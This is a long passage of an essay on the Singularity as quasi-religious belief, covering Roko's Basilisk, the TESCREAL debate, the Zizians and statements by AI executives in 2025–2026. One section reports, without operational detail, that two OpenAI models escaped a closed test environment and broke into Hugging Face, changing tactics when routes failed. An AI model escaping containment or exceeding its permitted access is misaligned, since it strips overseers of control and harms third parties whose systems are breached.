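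Cegłowski wanted less fear of this kind and more attention to what AI was already doing. He thought programmers were building a powerful system of surveillance and control for people "distracted by a crazy idea", and he believed the idea was making the industry's leaders worse. Bostrom had listed six skills a machine would need to take over the world, including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. Cegłowski thought some believers, such as Sam Altman, were working through the list themselves.

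In a 2016 Boing Boing post, Doctorow recommended the talk and called the idea "fundamentally evidence-free". In 2005, after interviewing Kurzweil, he could not decide whether the Singularity was a technical belief or a spiritual one.

### From Bible college to Kurzweil

The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn had held both Christian and transhumanist beliefs. She studied theology at the Moody Bible Institute in Chicago and lost her faith there. In an essay that *n+1* and then the *Guardian* published in 2017, she described reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* some years after losing her faith and being captivated. Her teachers had taught her that each age of history had its place in God's plan, and that the last would bring the Rapture and Christ's reign on earth. After she stopped believing this, history seemed to have no direction until she read Kurzweil. She later learned that the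 word "transhuman" had entered English in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes Dante's change as he rises into heaven.

O'Gieblyn's essay is unusually good evidence that the Singularity can do for a person what a religion did, because she could compare the two from experience. But it describes only one person's experience, and someone who had recently left Bible college was more likely than most readers to notice the resemblance. The essay is also about hope, so it is little evidence about people who expect machines to kill them.

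The Irish journalist Mark O'Connell met both transhumanists and AI safety researchers for his book *To Be a Machine* (2017). He visited the cryonics company Alcor, men who had implanted electronics under their own skin, and Zoltan Istvan, a transhumanist who campaigned for the American presidency in a bus built to look like a coffin. He also visited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff were trying to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. All these people fit the book's main subject, the fear of death, which had troubled O'Connell since the birth of his son. But a reader who knew nothing about AI safety would have first met its researchers alongside cryonicists.

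### Roko's Basilisk

In 2010 a LessWrong member using the name Roko suggested that a future superintelligence, otherwise kind, might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to build it. It could only threaten people who had thought of this in advance, so reading the argument would put a person in danger.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, which made it famous. He later said he had never thought the argument sound. Readers named it after the basilisk, a mythical serpent that kills with a look.

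Beth Singler, an anthropologist of religion then at Cambridge, compared the Basilisk with Pascal's wager. Both give people a reason to act now out of fear of what a being they have never met may do to them. She wanted to know why such an idea had taken hold among people who prided themselves on being reasonable and mostly called themselves atheists. She applied the concept of implicit religion, which describes commitments that resemble religious ones in people who do not think of themselves as religious. In a 2019 article based on fieldwork online and at a transhumanist event, she argued that talk about a future of intelligent machines contained despair as well as hope. This filled a gap in Geraci's account of Apocalyptic AI, which was mostly about its promise.

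The parallel with Pascal holds, but it is weaker evidence about rationalists than its fame suggests. Few of them seem to have believed in the Basilisk, and the argument needs an unusual decision theory in which a machine gains something by punishing people for choices they have already made. Stronger evidence is that the argument badly frightened at least a few readers. They took it seriously because they could not immediately refute it, a habit Alexander had learned to distrust in himself.

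### Seven ideologies and a lineage

By 2023 the goal was usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. The term has no agreed definition, as Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out, though OpenAI's charter describes it as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres asked why so many people were trying to build AGI, and traced the ambition to seven ideologies whose initials make up the acronym. Gebru had left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, and Torres is a former longtermist.

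| Ideology | What its adherents want | People linked with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | To overcome ageing, death and other human limits | Huxley, More, Bostrom |
| Extropianism | The same, with more optimism and freer markets | More, Yudkowsky |
| Singularitarianism | To bring about the Singularity, and safely | Yudkowsky, Kurzweil |
| Cosmism (modern) | To spread human and machine minds through space | Goertzel |
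| Rationalism | To reason better by correcting their own biases | Yudkowsky, Alexander |
| Effective altruism | To do the most good with their money and time | MacAskill, Ord |
| Longtermism | To protect and improve the far future | Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord |

William MacAskill and Toby Ord are Oxford philosophers. Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher who helped popularize the term "AGI" and was once director of research at the Singularity Institute.

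The evidence that these groups share people is strong, as the last column suggests, and so is some of the evidence that they share ideas. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind raise money. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried among the billionaires whom Gebru and Torres associate with the bundle. Tallinn and Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic, but the largest sums came from companies such as Microsoft and Google, which had ordinary commercial reasons to fund AI.

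Gebru and Torres also claim that the bundle descends from eugenics. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton proposed improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others. Governments later forcibly sterilized people they considered unfit. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to the University of Fribourg. Gebru and Torres call transhumanism part of a second wave of eugenics, which began in the 1990s and aims to improve people through technology within a single generation. Its supporters say they have nothing to do with the old prejudices.

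Gebru and Torres doubt this, citing an enthusiasm for measuring intelligence and sympathy for Charles Murray, a writer known for his claims about race and IQ. In the best-known example of such attitudes, Bostrom wrote in a 1996 email to the Extropians' list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and he used a racial slur. He apologized for the email in 2023.

Gebru and Torres argue that all seven ideologies share a religious character. Jaiswal reports that they find an eschatology in the bundle, with paradise if the machine is on our side and doom if it is not. They describe the goal as "a superior being akin to a machine-god". In 2023, people who wanted AI built as fast as possible were quarrelling in public with people who expected it to kill everyone, whom they called doomers. The critics saw this as a dispute over whether the machine-god would be kind. *The TESCREAL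 Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, cites Torres's view that the visions of the future held by accelerationists and effective altruists are "more or less identical".

Gebru and Torres concluded that nobody should try to build AGI. They urged researchers to work instead on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. Engineers can test a speech recognizer because they know its purpose, but nobody can list every situation that a system meant to do everything has to handle. They added that the largest models use a great deal of energy, that the resulting harm falls mainly on poor and marginalized people, and that talk of extinction lets companies call themselves safety organizations while selling unsafe products. These are the most useful arguments in the paper, and none of them depends on its claims about Galton or the machine-god.

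### Replies to the acronym

*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, by Ozy Brennan, is the fullest reply to Torres from within the effective altruism movement. It appeared in *Asterisk*, a magazine with close ties to the movement. Brennan accepts that outsiders may need a guide to ideas that people in Silicon Valley take for granted, but objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. An effective altruist may fear advanced AI, or only buy mosquito nets, and have no wish to live for ever. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that he had never met a believer in cosmism, one of the seven.

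The groups covered by the acronym TESCREAL disagree about the race to build AGI, which the acronym is supposed to explain. Yudkowsky arguably belongs to at least four of the seven movements, yet in March 2023 he called in *Time* magazine for a worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. A theory that his ideology drives the race has to explain why he wants to stop it. Altman's tweet suggests a partial explanation, since Yudkowsky's warnings seem to have drawn people into building AGI. The theory then explains where the ambition came from, but explains much less about what the people who share these ideas now want.

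Sceptics of AGI have made a similar criticism. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) lists Gebru and Torres among the critics who may be treating AGI as a more uniform idea than it is. James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh went further and called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory.

The lineage from eugenics does not refute anything either. Huxley helped to found the World Wildlife Fund in 1961, while he was president of the Eugenics Society, and this is not usually held against the charity. Lineage matters if the old attitudes survive, which makes Bostrom's email more relevant than Huxley's presidency. But the email counts against Bostrom's judgement about people and has no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine could be controlled.

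The acronym also leaves out people who came to fear AI without having been on the Extropians' email list. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the danger. Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, gave similar warnings. As early as 1951, Alan Turing expected machines to take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might give a machine a purpose they did not really want and be unable to stop it in time.

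By 2023 some such researchers were borrowing arguments from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which a defender of the acronym could cite in its support. But weighing someone's argument does not make a scientist part of their movement. Hinton, who said that he was "mildly depressed", attributed part of the disagreement to temperament, which is at least a simpler explanation than the influence of eugenics.

### Andreessen's cult

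The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen used the comparison for the opposite purpose. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, he wrote that "AI risk" had "developed into a cult" and had drawn in some real experts and wealthy donors as well as fringe figures. He placed it in the long Western tradition of millenarian movements that expect an apocalypse. He divided the people calling for regulation into true believers and opportunists, meaning company heads who hoped that rules would protect them from competition. He wanted big companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they could.

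Andreessen offered almost no evidence for the charge beyond the extremity of the beliefs, and he had invested heavily in AI companies. His own side was just as easy to describe in religious terms. In October 2023 he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which paragraph after paragraph begins "We believe", as in a creed. He ends it with a list of patron saints, and he says in it that slowing AI down would be a form of murder because AI could prevent deaths. He also adopted his critics' label. According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, his Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList".

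Within a year, Andreessen had called AI safety a cult because he wanted more AI built, and Gebru and Torres had found the same apocalyptic pattern in both AI safety and Andreessen's camp because they wanted less built. Cegłowski had wanted less fear of AI, but he trusted the industry no more than Gebru did. The comparison with religion fits all three programmes because it describes how people hold a belief. To reach a policy, each critic also needed a separate judgement about how dangerous the machines are and to whom.

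### Faith and the race to build

The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker published *More Everything Forever* in April 2025. He groups Kurzweil, Yudkowsky, the longtermists and the space industry's billionaires because they share a dream of endless growth, with immortal people spreading among the stars. Becker's best arguments concern physical limits. If the world's energy use grew by 2.3 percent a year, it would rise about tenfold each century, and in a little over 1,300 years people would need the sun's entire output. This is a strong argument against promises of endless growth, but it hardly addresses the fear of AI, since a machine could do a great deal of harm long before it reached such limits.

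Becker also makes a political argument. According to the political scientist Henry Farrell, who reviewed the book for *Lawfare*, Becker thinks that people who accept physical limits have to face difficult problems that dreamers would rather wish away. Farrell (2026) republished the review in *What AI debates have to do with alchemy*, where he compares the AI leaders with the alchemists who won the support of the emperor Rudolf II and wasted his money looking for the Philosopher's Stone. He adds that rulers are listening again, and that the Biden administration bet American security on AGI being close.

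Cegłowski had used the same comparison more generously. He said the alchemists were careful experimenters who lacked the right instruments, and that one element can be turned into another. That discovery led to nuclear weapons instead of gold. If AGI resembles alchemy in this way, its believers may be wrong about how to achieve it and what it will be good for, but right that something enormous is possible.

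In *Making AI Inevitable* (first circulated as a preprint in August 2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, ask what a person has to assume to expect AGI soon. They divide the debate into transformationalists and sceptics. Transformationalists must believe that a machine can be intelligent, that people could recognize such intelligence, that patterns from the distant past will hold, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Fisher and Severini conclude that anyone who is sure of all this is relying on "a sort of faith in technology", but they accept that a more modest version of the belief can be defended.

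They have a good historical example in Henry Adams, the American historian who in 1909 extrapolated from the growth of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. They also show that sceptics rely on curves. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's old opponent, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of the population, but in the United States it has reached about 92 percent.

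Fisher and Severini are less convincing about Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* he replaced Kurzweil's curves with surveys of experts, and they suspect that the experts were repeating Singularitarian ideas, since about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the pollsters. But the most cited authors in AI, whom the pollsters approached separately, also gave at least even odds of human-level machines by the middle of the century. Few of them replied, so their answers count against the suspicion but do not disprove it. Good's argument also shows that belief in AGI does not require exponential growth to continue forever.

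Fisher and Severini's most important point is that governments and companies that think AGI is inevitable will race to be first, as Vinge had argued, so if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. This differs from religious prophecy, because investors who expect AGI help bring it about by paying for the chips, while a preacher who expects the Rapture does nothing to bring it nearer. Fisher and Severini want governments to keep their freedom to choose, and they want historians and philosophers to join the debate. They blame universities for dismissing such questions when people from the technology industry raised them.

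Other critics focused on the companies' commercial interest in the belief. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* says that OpenAI and others revived the term AGI in the 2010s and later made it "central to their marketing efforts". In an October 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Will Douglas Heaven called AGI the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time. He argued that it is as flexible as a conspiracy theory, because believers can always move the date or change the definition, and that it promises salvation to those who see the hidden truth. He is right that the definitions move, which makes claims about AGI hard to test. But a conspiracy theory normally claims that powerful people are hiding a plot, and the companies that want to build AGI state that aim in their charters.

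### The Zizians

The most damaging press coverage, in 2025, concerned a small group around the blogger Ziz LaSota, who had moved to the San Francisco area to take part in rationalist circles. The Associated Press and other outlets linked the group, which reporters called the Zizians, to six deaths in three states. In November 2022 a landlord in Vallejo, California, shot one member dead during what prosecutors describe as an attack by his tenants. At the end of that year, the parents of an associate of the group were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. The landlord survived the 2022 attack but was stabbed to death in January 2025. Three days later a Border Patrol agent and a person associated with the group died in a gunfight in Vermont.

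Much of this rested on accusations. Prosecutors had charged one person with murdering the landlord and another with murdering the agent, but neither had been tried when the main accounts appeared. Police had charged nobody with the deaths in Pennsylvania. Officers arrested LaSota in Maryland in February 2025 on trespassing and gun charges, but no prosecutor had accused LaSota of killing anyone.

The group's ideas came partly from the rationalists. Reporters described a mixture of strict veganism, a theory that the two halves of the brain can be different people, and arguments from LessWrong about never giving in to threats. But the group had turned against the rationalist organizations by 2019, when police arrested LaSota and three others at a protest outside a retreat run by the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley charity that taught reasoning skills. Treating the Zizians as typical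 rationalists would be as misleading as treating a violent sect as typical of the church it had left and denounced.

Brennan had defended the community against Torres but did not consider the question settled. In a second *Asterisk* essay in August 2025, Brennan asked why the rationalists had produced several cult-like groups. Part of Brennan's answer was that the movement attracts unhappy young people who want to be told how to think and how to save the world. Brennan argued that such people can talk one another into almost anything when they live together, cut off from others and convinced that everything depends on them. This warning is more specific than the label "cult", and it supports Cegłowski's fear of people who trust a long chain of abstract reasoning.

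It is not known whether the risk is higher among rationalists than elsewhere. The Zizians were perhaps a dozen people, while LessWrong's surveys have drawn replies from thousands. A fair test would count violent or abusive offshoots among churches, political movements and other communities of similar size and age, but nobody seems to have done one. The killings are also not evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous, just as the Unabomber's crimes did not settle the argument that had troubled Joy.

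## Company leaders adopt the word, 2025 to 2026

Yudkowsky's institute dropped the word "Singularity" from its name in 2013, and a year later Bostrom avoided it because of its associations. Leaders of companies that build AI brought it back. In January 2025 Altman posted a six-word story on X: "near the singularity; unclear which side." He explained that it could be about how hard it is to know when the critical moment of a takeoff, the start of an intelligence explosion, has happened. Over the next two years, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Stripe and Tesla all used the word, usually with different meanings.

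### Altman's gentle version

In June 2025, Altman published a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, in which he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. He remarked that everything still looked normal, since robots were not walking the streets and people still died of disease. He expected systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026 and robots that could do physical work in 2027. He thought people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quoted long stretches of the post in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* to argue with them.

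He described three feedback loops. AI tools were already helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", though he said it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. The money AI earned was paying for more data centres. The third loop, involving robots, would come later. People might have to make the first million humanoid robots in the old way, but those robots could then run the mines, trucks and factories needed to make more robots and chips.

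Altman's essay mostly fits accelerating change, one of the three meanings of the singularity that Yudkowsky distinguished in 2007. Altman borrowed the phrase "event horizon", Vinge's image for the point where prediction fails, but he also made many predictions. The intelligence explosion appears only in an early form. His main idea was that people living through the singularity experience it "bit by bit", because each wonder soon becomes routine. Kurzweil similarly told Doctorow in 2005 that the Singularity would be gradual and smooth.

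Mowshowitz objected that building superintelligence would make the world strange, even if being close to building it did not. He also thought that loving families and swimming in lakes set a very low bar, since people did both in 1000 BCE. Altman expected people to merge with machines slowly. Mowshowitz replied that in chess, a person working with a computer could for a while beat a computer alone, but then computers improved until the person added nothing. To address the dangers, Altman advised solving the alignment problem, which means making AI systems act on what people really want in the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He did not say how to solve alignment, and without a solution there is no reason to expect the singularity to be gentle.

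Press coverage soon left out Altman's caveat about the larva. Kahn (2025) wrote in his *Fortune* article, *Past the event horizon?*, that Altman thought humanity had passed the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reported that nearly 600,000 people had read Altman's essay, and the article's writer thought many of his statements sounded more like "hustles" or "pitches" than serious thought about the future.

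### Musk, Stripe and the foothills

Musk posted "We have entered the Singularity" and "2026 is the year of the Singularity" in one week of January 2026, according to *Elon Musk And Sam Altman Claim 2026 Is The Year*, an article on thewinepress, a religious blog hostile to both men. He did not define the word, so it is unclear which of the three meanings he had in mind or what would show him to be wrong.

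Early in 2026, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe with his brother John, said there was "at least a reasonable chance" that people would look back on the first quarter as the beginning of the singularity. His evidence, recorded in *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*, was that more businesses had signed up with Stripe in 2025 than in earlier years, and that on average each was doing better.

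At Stripe's conference in late April, Collison told Altman that the company had "kind of arbitrarily decided" that the singularity started on 1 January, which made it day 119. Altman replied that it felt as if they were "somehow in the takeoff", and said of the date, "I won't fight it." In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), he explained that the models had become very good around the turn of the year, especially at programming, and that each week now felt a little different from the last.

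The next day Collison put the same claim to Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, two investors who had gone to work at Meta (transcript in Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*). Friedman accepted the claim but called this the slow part, because improving a model still depended on people who hold meetings, make mistakes and have to sleep, and he said every AI company was trying to remove those people from the process. So he was using the word for the run-up to an intelligence explosion rather than the explosion itself.

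Gross admitted that nobody knew what a singularity was, or even whether it would push prices up or down. The best comparison he could find was China's entry into the World Trade Organization, which had connected a cheaper producer to the world economy and let consumers buy far more for their money. The comparison is sensible, but it doesn't fit the word "singularity", which implies an event that makes prediction impossible. Economists have studied what happened after China joined, so they would have a precedent on which to base predictions.

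In August the Collisons and Stripe's president, William Gaybrick, repeated the claim in a letter to investors. Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* reports that they conceded the term was vague and possibly overused, but said they had run the business for eight months on the assumption that the singularity had begun. They cited a break in long-term trends, above all a sharp rise in the number of new companies.

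This is the easiest of the executives' claims to check, and also the most modest. Anyone can count new companies, but a cheap and useful technology would increase their number even without a singularity, much as the web did in the 1990s. Stripe's customers are also an unusual sample of the economy. The company's revenue rose 41 percent in the first half of 2026, and the share that came from AI and cryptocurrency companies had more than doubled in a year.

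Demis Hassabis was the most careful. On 20 May, after Google's annual developer conference, he said that humanity was in "the foothills of the singularity". He described the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, as a dress rehearsal. Hassabis had known the word since at least 2010, when he spoke at the Singularity Summit. His phrase fits any of the three meanings because it places the singularity in the future without describing it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI companies, thought this was the safer thing to say. It is safer partly because events in the next few years could not easily contradict it.

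### The lunch-table joke

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 22 July Musk replied "We are in the Singularity" to a post that mentioned the break-in. Three days later the *Relentless* podcast released an interview in which Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

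Altman said he had been waiting for this all his life and expected it to be "hugely positive", but he did not define "singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI had reached the point of improving itself. In *Fortune*, Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026) took him to mean a gradual change that starts while people are still in control, and contrasted this with the "unmistakable break" it attributed to Kurzweil. But Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the change would look like a rupture only to people without enhanced brains. A break for everyone is closer to Vinge's view.

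Altman also said that this was "the moment that we used to talk about at the lunch table" about ten years earlier, though not seriously. He and his colleagues did not then expect to see superintelligence themselves. OpenAI's founders had set up a company to build human-level AI, so if even they did not discuss the singularity seriously, most of the industry probably took it no more seriously. This fits Nilsson's complaint that younger researchers avoided the subject to protect their reputations.

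But the recollection is weaker evidence than it looks. Altman had good reason to make the contrast dramatic, and in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he had written on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The thought of it happening soon may have been what seemed funny over lunch. He also did not mention religion, so his memory shows that the idea had low standing but not why.

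### What the sceptics replied

Most specialists whom reporters asked said Altman was wrong. *AI singularity explained*, an article by Shivam in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, collects several replies given to *Business Insider*. Stuart Russell doubted that Altman himself believed his claim, because Altman had said only a month earlier that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who thinks people may never be able to control a superintelligence, said that "rapid progress is not itself the singularity". Both men fear advanced AI, so they had no motive to play it down.

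Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where a traveller crosses the event horizon and is cut off from the rest of the universe for ever, yet notices nothing unusual. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because the systems could not keep learning from their work. He said using one was like working with a brilliant recruit who was always on the first day of the job. The black hole comparison is physically accurate, but it makes the claim impossible to check from the inside. His point about learning is more useful, because researchers can test whether a system learns on the job.

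Others objected that the Hugging Face models had not chosen their own aims. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group said that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. The models had been trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The economist Ajay Agrawal said that AI systems "do not want anything". These objections are relevant to fears of a machine rebellion, but they do not refute Good's argument. A machine with no wants of its own could still start an intelligence explosion by designing a better successor on its owners' instructions.

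Barrat, whose book on the dangers of AI revived interest in Good, was the only one of Shivam's experts to agree with Altman. He cited the break-in as proof that AI had already "slipped from our control". Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 separate actions by the attacker over several days and found that it changed tactics whenever one route failed. That is alarming, but losing control of a system for several days is a security failure. None of the three meanings of "singularity" requires such a failure, and it could happen with a much weaker machine.

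Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complained that none of the executives had defined the term, and he tested several definitions himself. If the singularity means growth beyond human control, he wrote, people can still switch the machines off. If it means merging with computers, as Kurzweil told *Time*, nobody has done it. If it means that nobody can see into the future, he did not think that had happened either. If it means Good's ultraintelligent machine, current systems could by his count do at most two of ten tasks from an earlier bet about what AI would be able to do.

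Marcus's tests refute Musk's claim on nearly every reading. They are less decisive about whether an intelligence explosion could be starting, because a system might be very good at AI research and still fail most of his tasks. He also pointed to companies that had replaced staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. This is evidence about how useful AI is at work, but no definition of the singularity involves employment. Marcus did not rule out superintelligence, though he thought it unlikely before 2030.

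Two business professors at the University of Sydney replied to Altman in Riemer and Peter (2026), *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. The Week quotes their argument that there is "no single ladder" for people and machines to climb. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. Chalmers had answered this objection in 2010 by arguing that an intelligence explosion needs only one ability that improves itself and some others that improve along with it.

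Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, said on a podcast in March that he thought human-level AI had in effect been achieved. By the summer he was dismissing talk of the singularity as speculative and "made up". The two remarks are consistent if the singularity is a further step beyond human-level AI. His scepticism is some evidence against the theory that executives use the word simply because it sells, since hardly anyone has made more money from excitement about AI than he has.

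Shivam found the clearest sign of acceleration in how often the companies released models. Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model and 73 days to the one after that. Each gap was about 0.4 times as long as the one before. If this pattern had continued, the next gap would have been about 29 days, and infinitely many models would have appeared within seven weeks. Instead, the gaps averaged about 60 days in 2026. Release dates are partly a marketing decision, as Shivam notes, and a pattern in only three gaps can easily look like a singularity.

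### Clark at the IMF

On 17 October Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. He gave the Per Jacobsson lecture, a long-established event for economists, bankers and finance officials, and published the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He told the audience that researchers and science-fiction writers had long forecast a time when AI would speed up science so much that people could hardly keep up. "They call this the singularity," he said, and he thought the year had brought convincing evidence that it had begun.

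Clark started from the decline in research productivity that Thorstad had cited against an intelligence explosion. Clark thought AI might reverse the decline, because it could do some of the researchers' work. It had already done so for programming, and he saw the first signs of this in science. In mathematics, AI systems had proposed solutions to famous open problems, sometimes supplying the central insight. Biologists had used AI to design viruses from scratch, and AI systems were learning to run laboratory equipment remotely. He was most struck that largely the same models did all these things.

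Clark cited Vinge's 1993 essay as his authority, quoting its account of a moment when the old models stop working and "a new reality rules". But Vinge's prediction depends on a greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, and Clark's examples show AI helping to drive it, often on problems that people chose. In May he had written in *Import AI 458* (2026) that people "might soon" be able to build a system clever enough to develop its own successor, and in June Anthropic said of that goal, "We are not there yet." The scientific results that appeared over the following months are good evidence that AI is speeding up science, but they do not meet Vinge's condition.

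Clark also differed from Vinge, who thought that the human era would end shortly after the singularity. Clark asked his audience to plan for the singularity and make sure that countries shared its benefits, which assumes that finance ministries will still matter afterwards. He said that he would write about the risks later. He also told his readers openly that he was both narrating what was happening in AI and helping to bring it about, which supports Fisher and Severini's point that belief in rapid progress can help to produce it.

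The table compares the statements with the three meanings.

| Speaker | Accelerating change | Event horizon | Intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | Yes, with dates | Uses the phrase but makes predictions | "Larval" |
| Musk, January and July 2026 | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | Implied | Still ahead | Still ahead |
| Altman, July 2026 | Implied | Unstated | Unstated |
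| Collisons, August 2026 | Yes, from new companies | Only that the world is harder to predict | Not claimed |
| Clark, October 2026 | Yes, for all of science | Quotes Vinge but makes predictions | AI contributes to its own development |

Accelerating change is the only meaning of "singularity" that any of the leaders clearly asserted. It also resembles the Rapture least, since it involves no sudden break or escape.

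Press coverage had changed too. In 2007 *Fortune* had quoted Kapor's jibe that the Singularity was intelligent design for clever people. For its December 2026 issue the magazine produced a package called "Welcome to the Singularity". In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), six executives, researchers and philosophers discuss whether AI can be good, whether people should merge with it and whether it will be conscious. Kurzweil, who now advises a company that makes brain-computer interfaces, says that expanding how we think is "the definition of humans". Schneider warns in the same piece that people who enhance themselves may end their own lives without knowing it. The two had disagreed about this for years, but a business magazine was now presenting it as a practical question.

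### Faith or marketing?

Once rich companies held the belief, critics could say that the executives believed in superintelligence as others believe in God, or that they did not really believe in it and were selling something. *Wenn Technologie zur Religion wird* ("When technology becomes religion"), an essay published in the German newspaper taz in June 2026, made both complaints. Its headline also welcomed readers to an AI church. The essay described a creed in which superintelligence may save humanity or appear as a punishing god, but it called the prophecies of doom mostly marketing, designed to advertise how powerful the product was.

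Faith and advertising could each explain the predictions of different executives, or of one executive on different days. But evidence for one is often evidence against the other, since a chief executive who predicts disaster only to raise money is not expressing a faith. A critic who uses both explanations at once can account for whatever an executive does, which is a reason to distrust the account.

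taz supported the religious reading with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who led his colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" It also mentioned a self-described Church of AI and Christian prayer groups at companies such as Google DeepMind. The prayer groups belong on a different list. According to Dnes.bg's *Създателите на ИИ се ужасяват от това, че се превръщат в Бог*, a Bulgarian article based on English-language reporting, a DeepMind researcher started a monthly prayer lunch after a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's systems had feelings. About a dozen people attend. They are Christians worried about AI, and they do not worship it.

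James O'Sullivan made a political version of the complaint in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), writing that today's "prophets" present a godlike machine as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. He improved on the older jokes about the Rapture by considering who gains from the belief. A preacher who predicted a date gained a congregation, but a company that persuades governments of its date may gain power stations and contracts. The argument weakens the companies' claim to be trusted, whether or not the machine is coming.

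*Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith* (Shullenberger, 2026), published in the *Washington Post* on 7 August, was the most prominent statement of the comparison that year. Shullenberger wrote that the first dreamers of AI wanted to perfect modern secular society, and gave IBM's pavilion at the 1964 World's Fair as his example. He thought Silicon Valley now resembled the "burned-over district", the part of western New York that religious revivals swept through in the early nineteenth century. The rivalry between Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's company reminded him of quarrels between sects. In his view, the industry had moved from dealing in means to dealing in ultimate ends, and he cited the teenage Yudkowsky, who had called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

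Shullenberger makes a good point about ends, because most companies do not ask what humanity is for. His history is less sound, since Good's joke about a man-made "deus ex machina" dates from 1965, a year after the World's Fair opened, so the theology was there from the start. Yudkowsky is also an odd example of the companies' faith, since he wants governments to stop the companies' work.

Dnes.bg reports that Arthur Mensch, head of the rival French AI company Mistral, told the *New York Times* that all the talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as a firm atheist he did not believe in it. The remark works well as a joke but not as an argument, because whether machines can match people at every mental task does not depend on whether God exists.

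### Antichrist and idol

Until then, most people who made the religious comparison had been secular and used "religion" as a criticism. Now Christians began to use their own vocabulary to argue for different positions.

In autumn 2025 Peter Thiel, an early investor in DeepMind, gave four lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before Christ returns. Acts 17 Collective, a non-profit that holds events for Christians in technology, organized them. According to newspapers that obtained recordings, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and he named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. taz mentioned his talk of Armageddon while describing the fear that superintelligence might punish people, but that was not Thiel's worry.

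In an interview that June, Thiel had argued that a tyrant could win power over the whole world by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising safety. On this view, the danger is the world government that would regulate AI. Good had proposed almost exactly such an arrangement in 1962, when he wanted a single "oracle" under the United Nations. Thiel's fear of tyranny deserves an answer, since a worldwide ban on training large AI systems would need strong enforcement, but invoking the Antichrist only adds an accusation against people who disagree.

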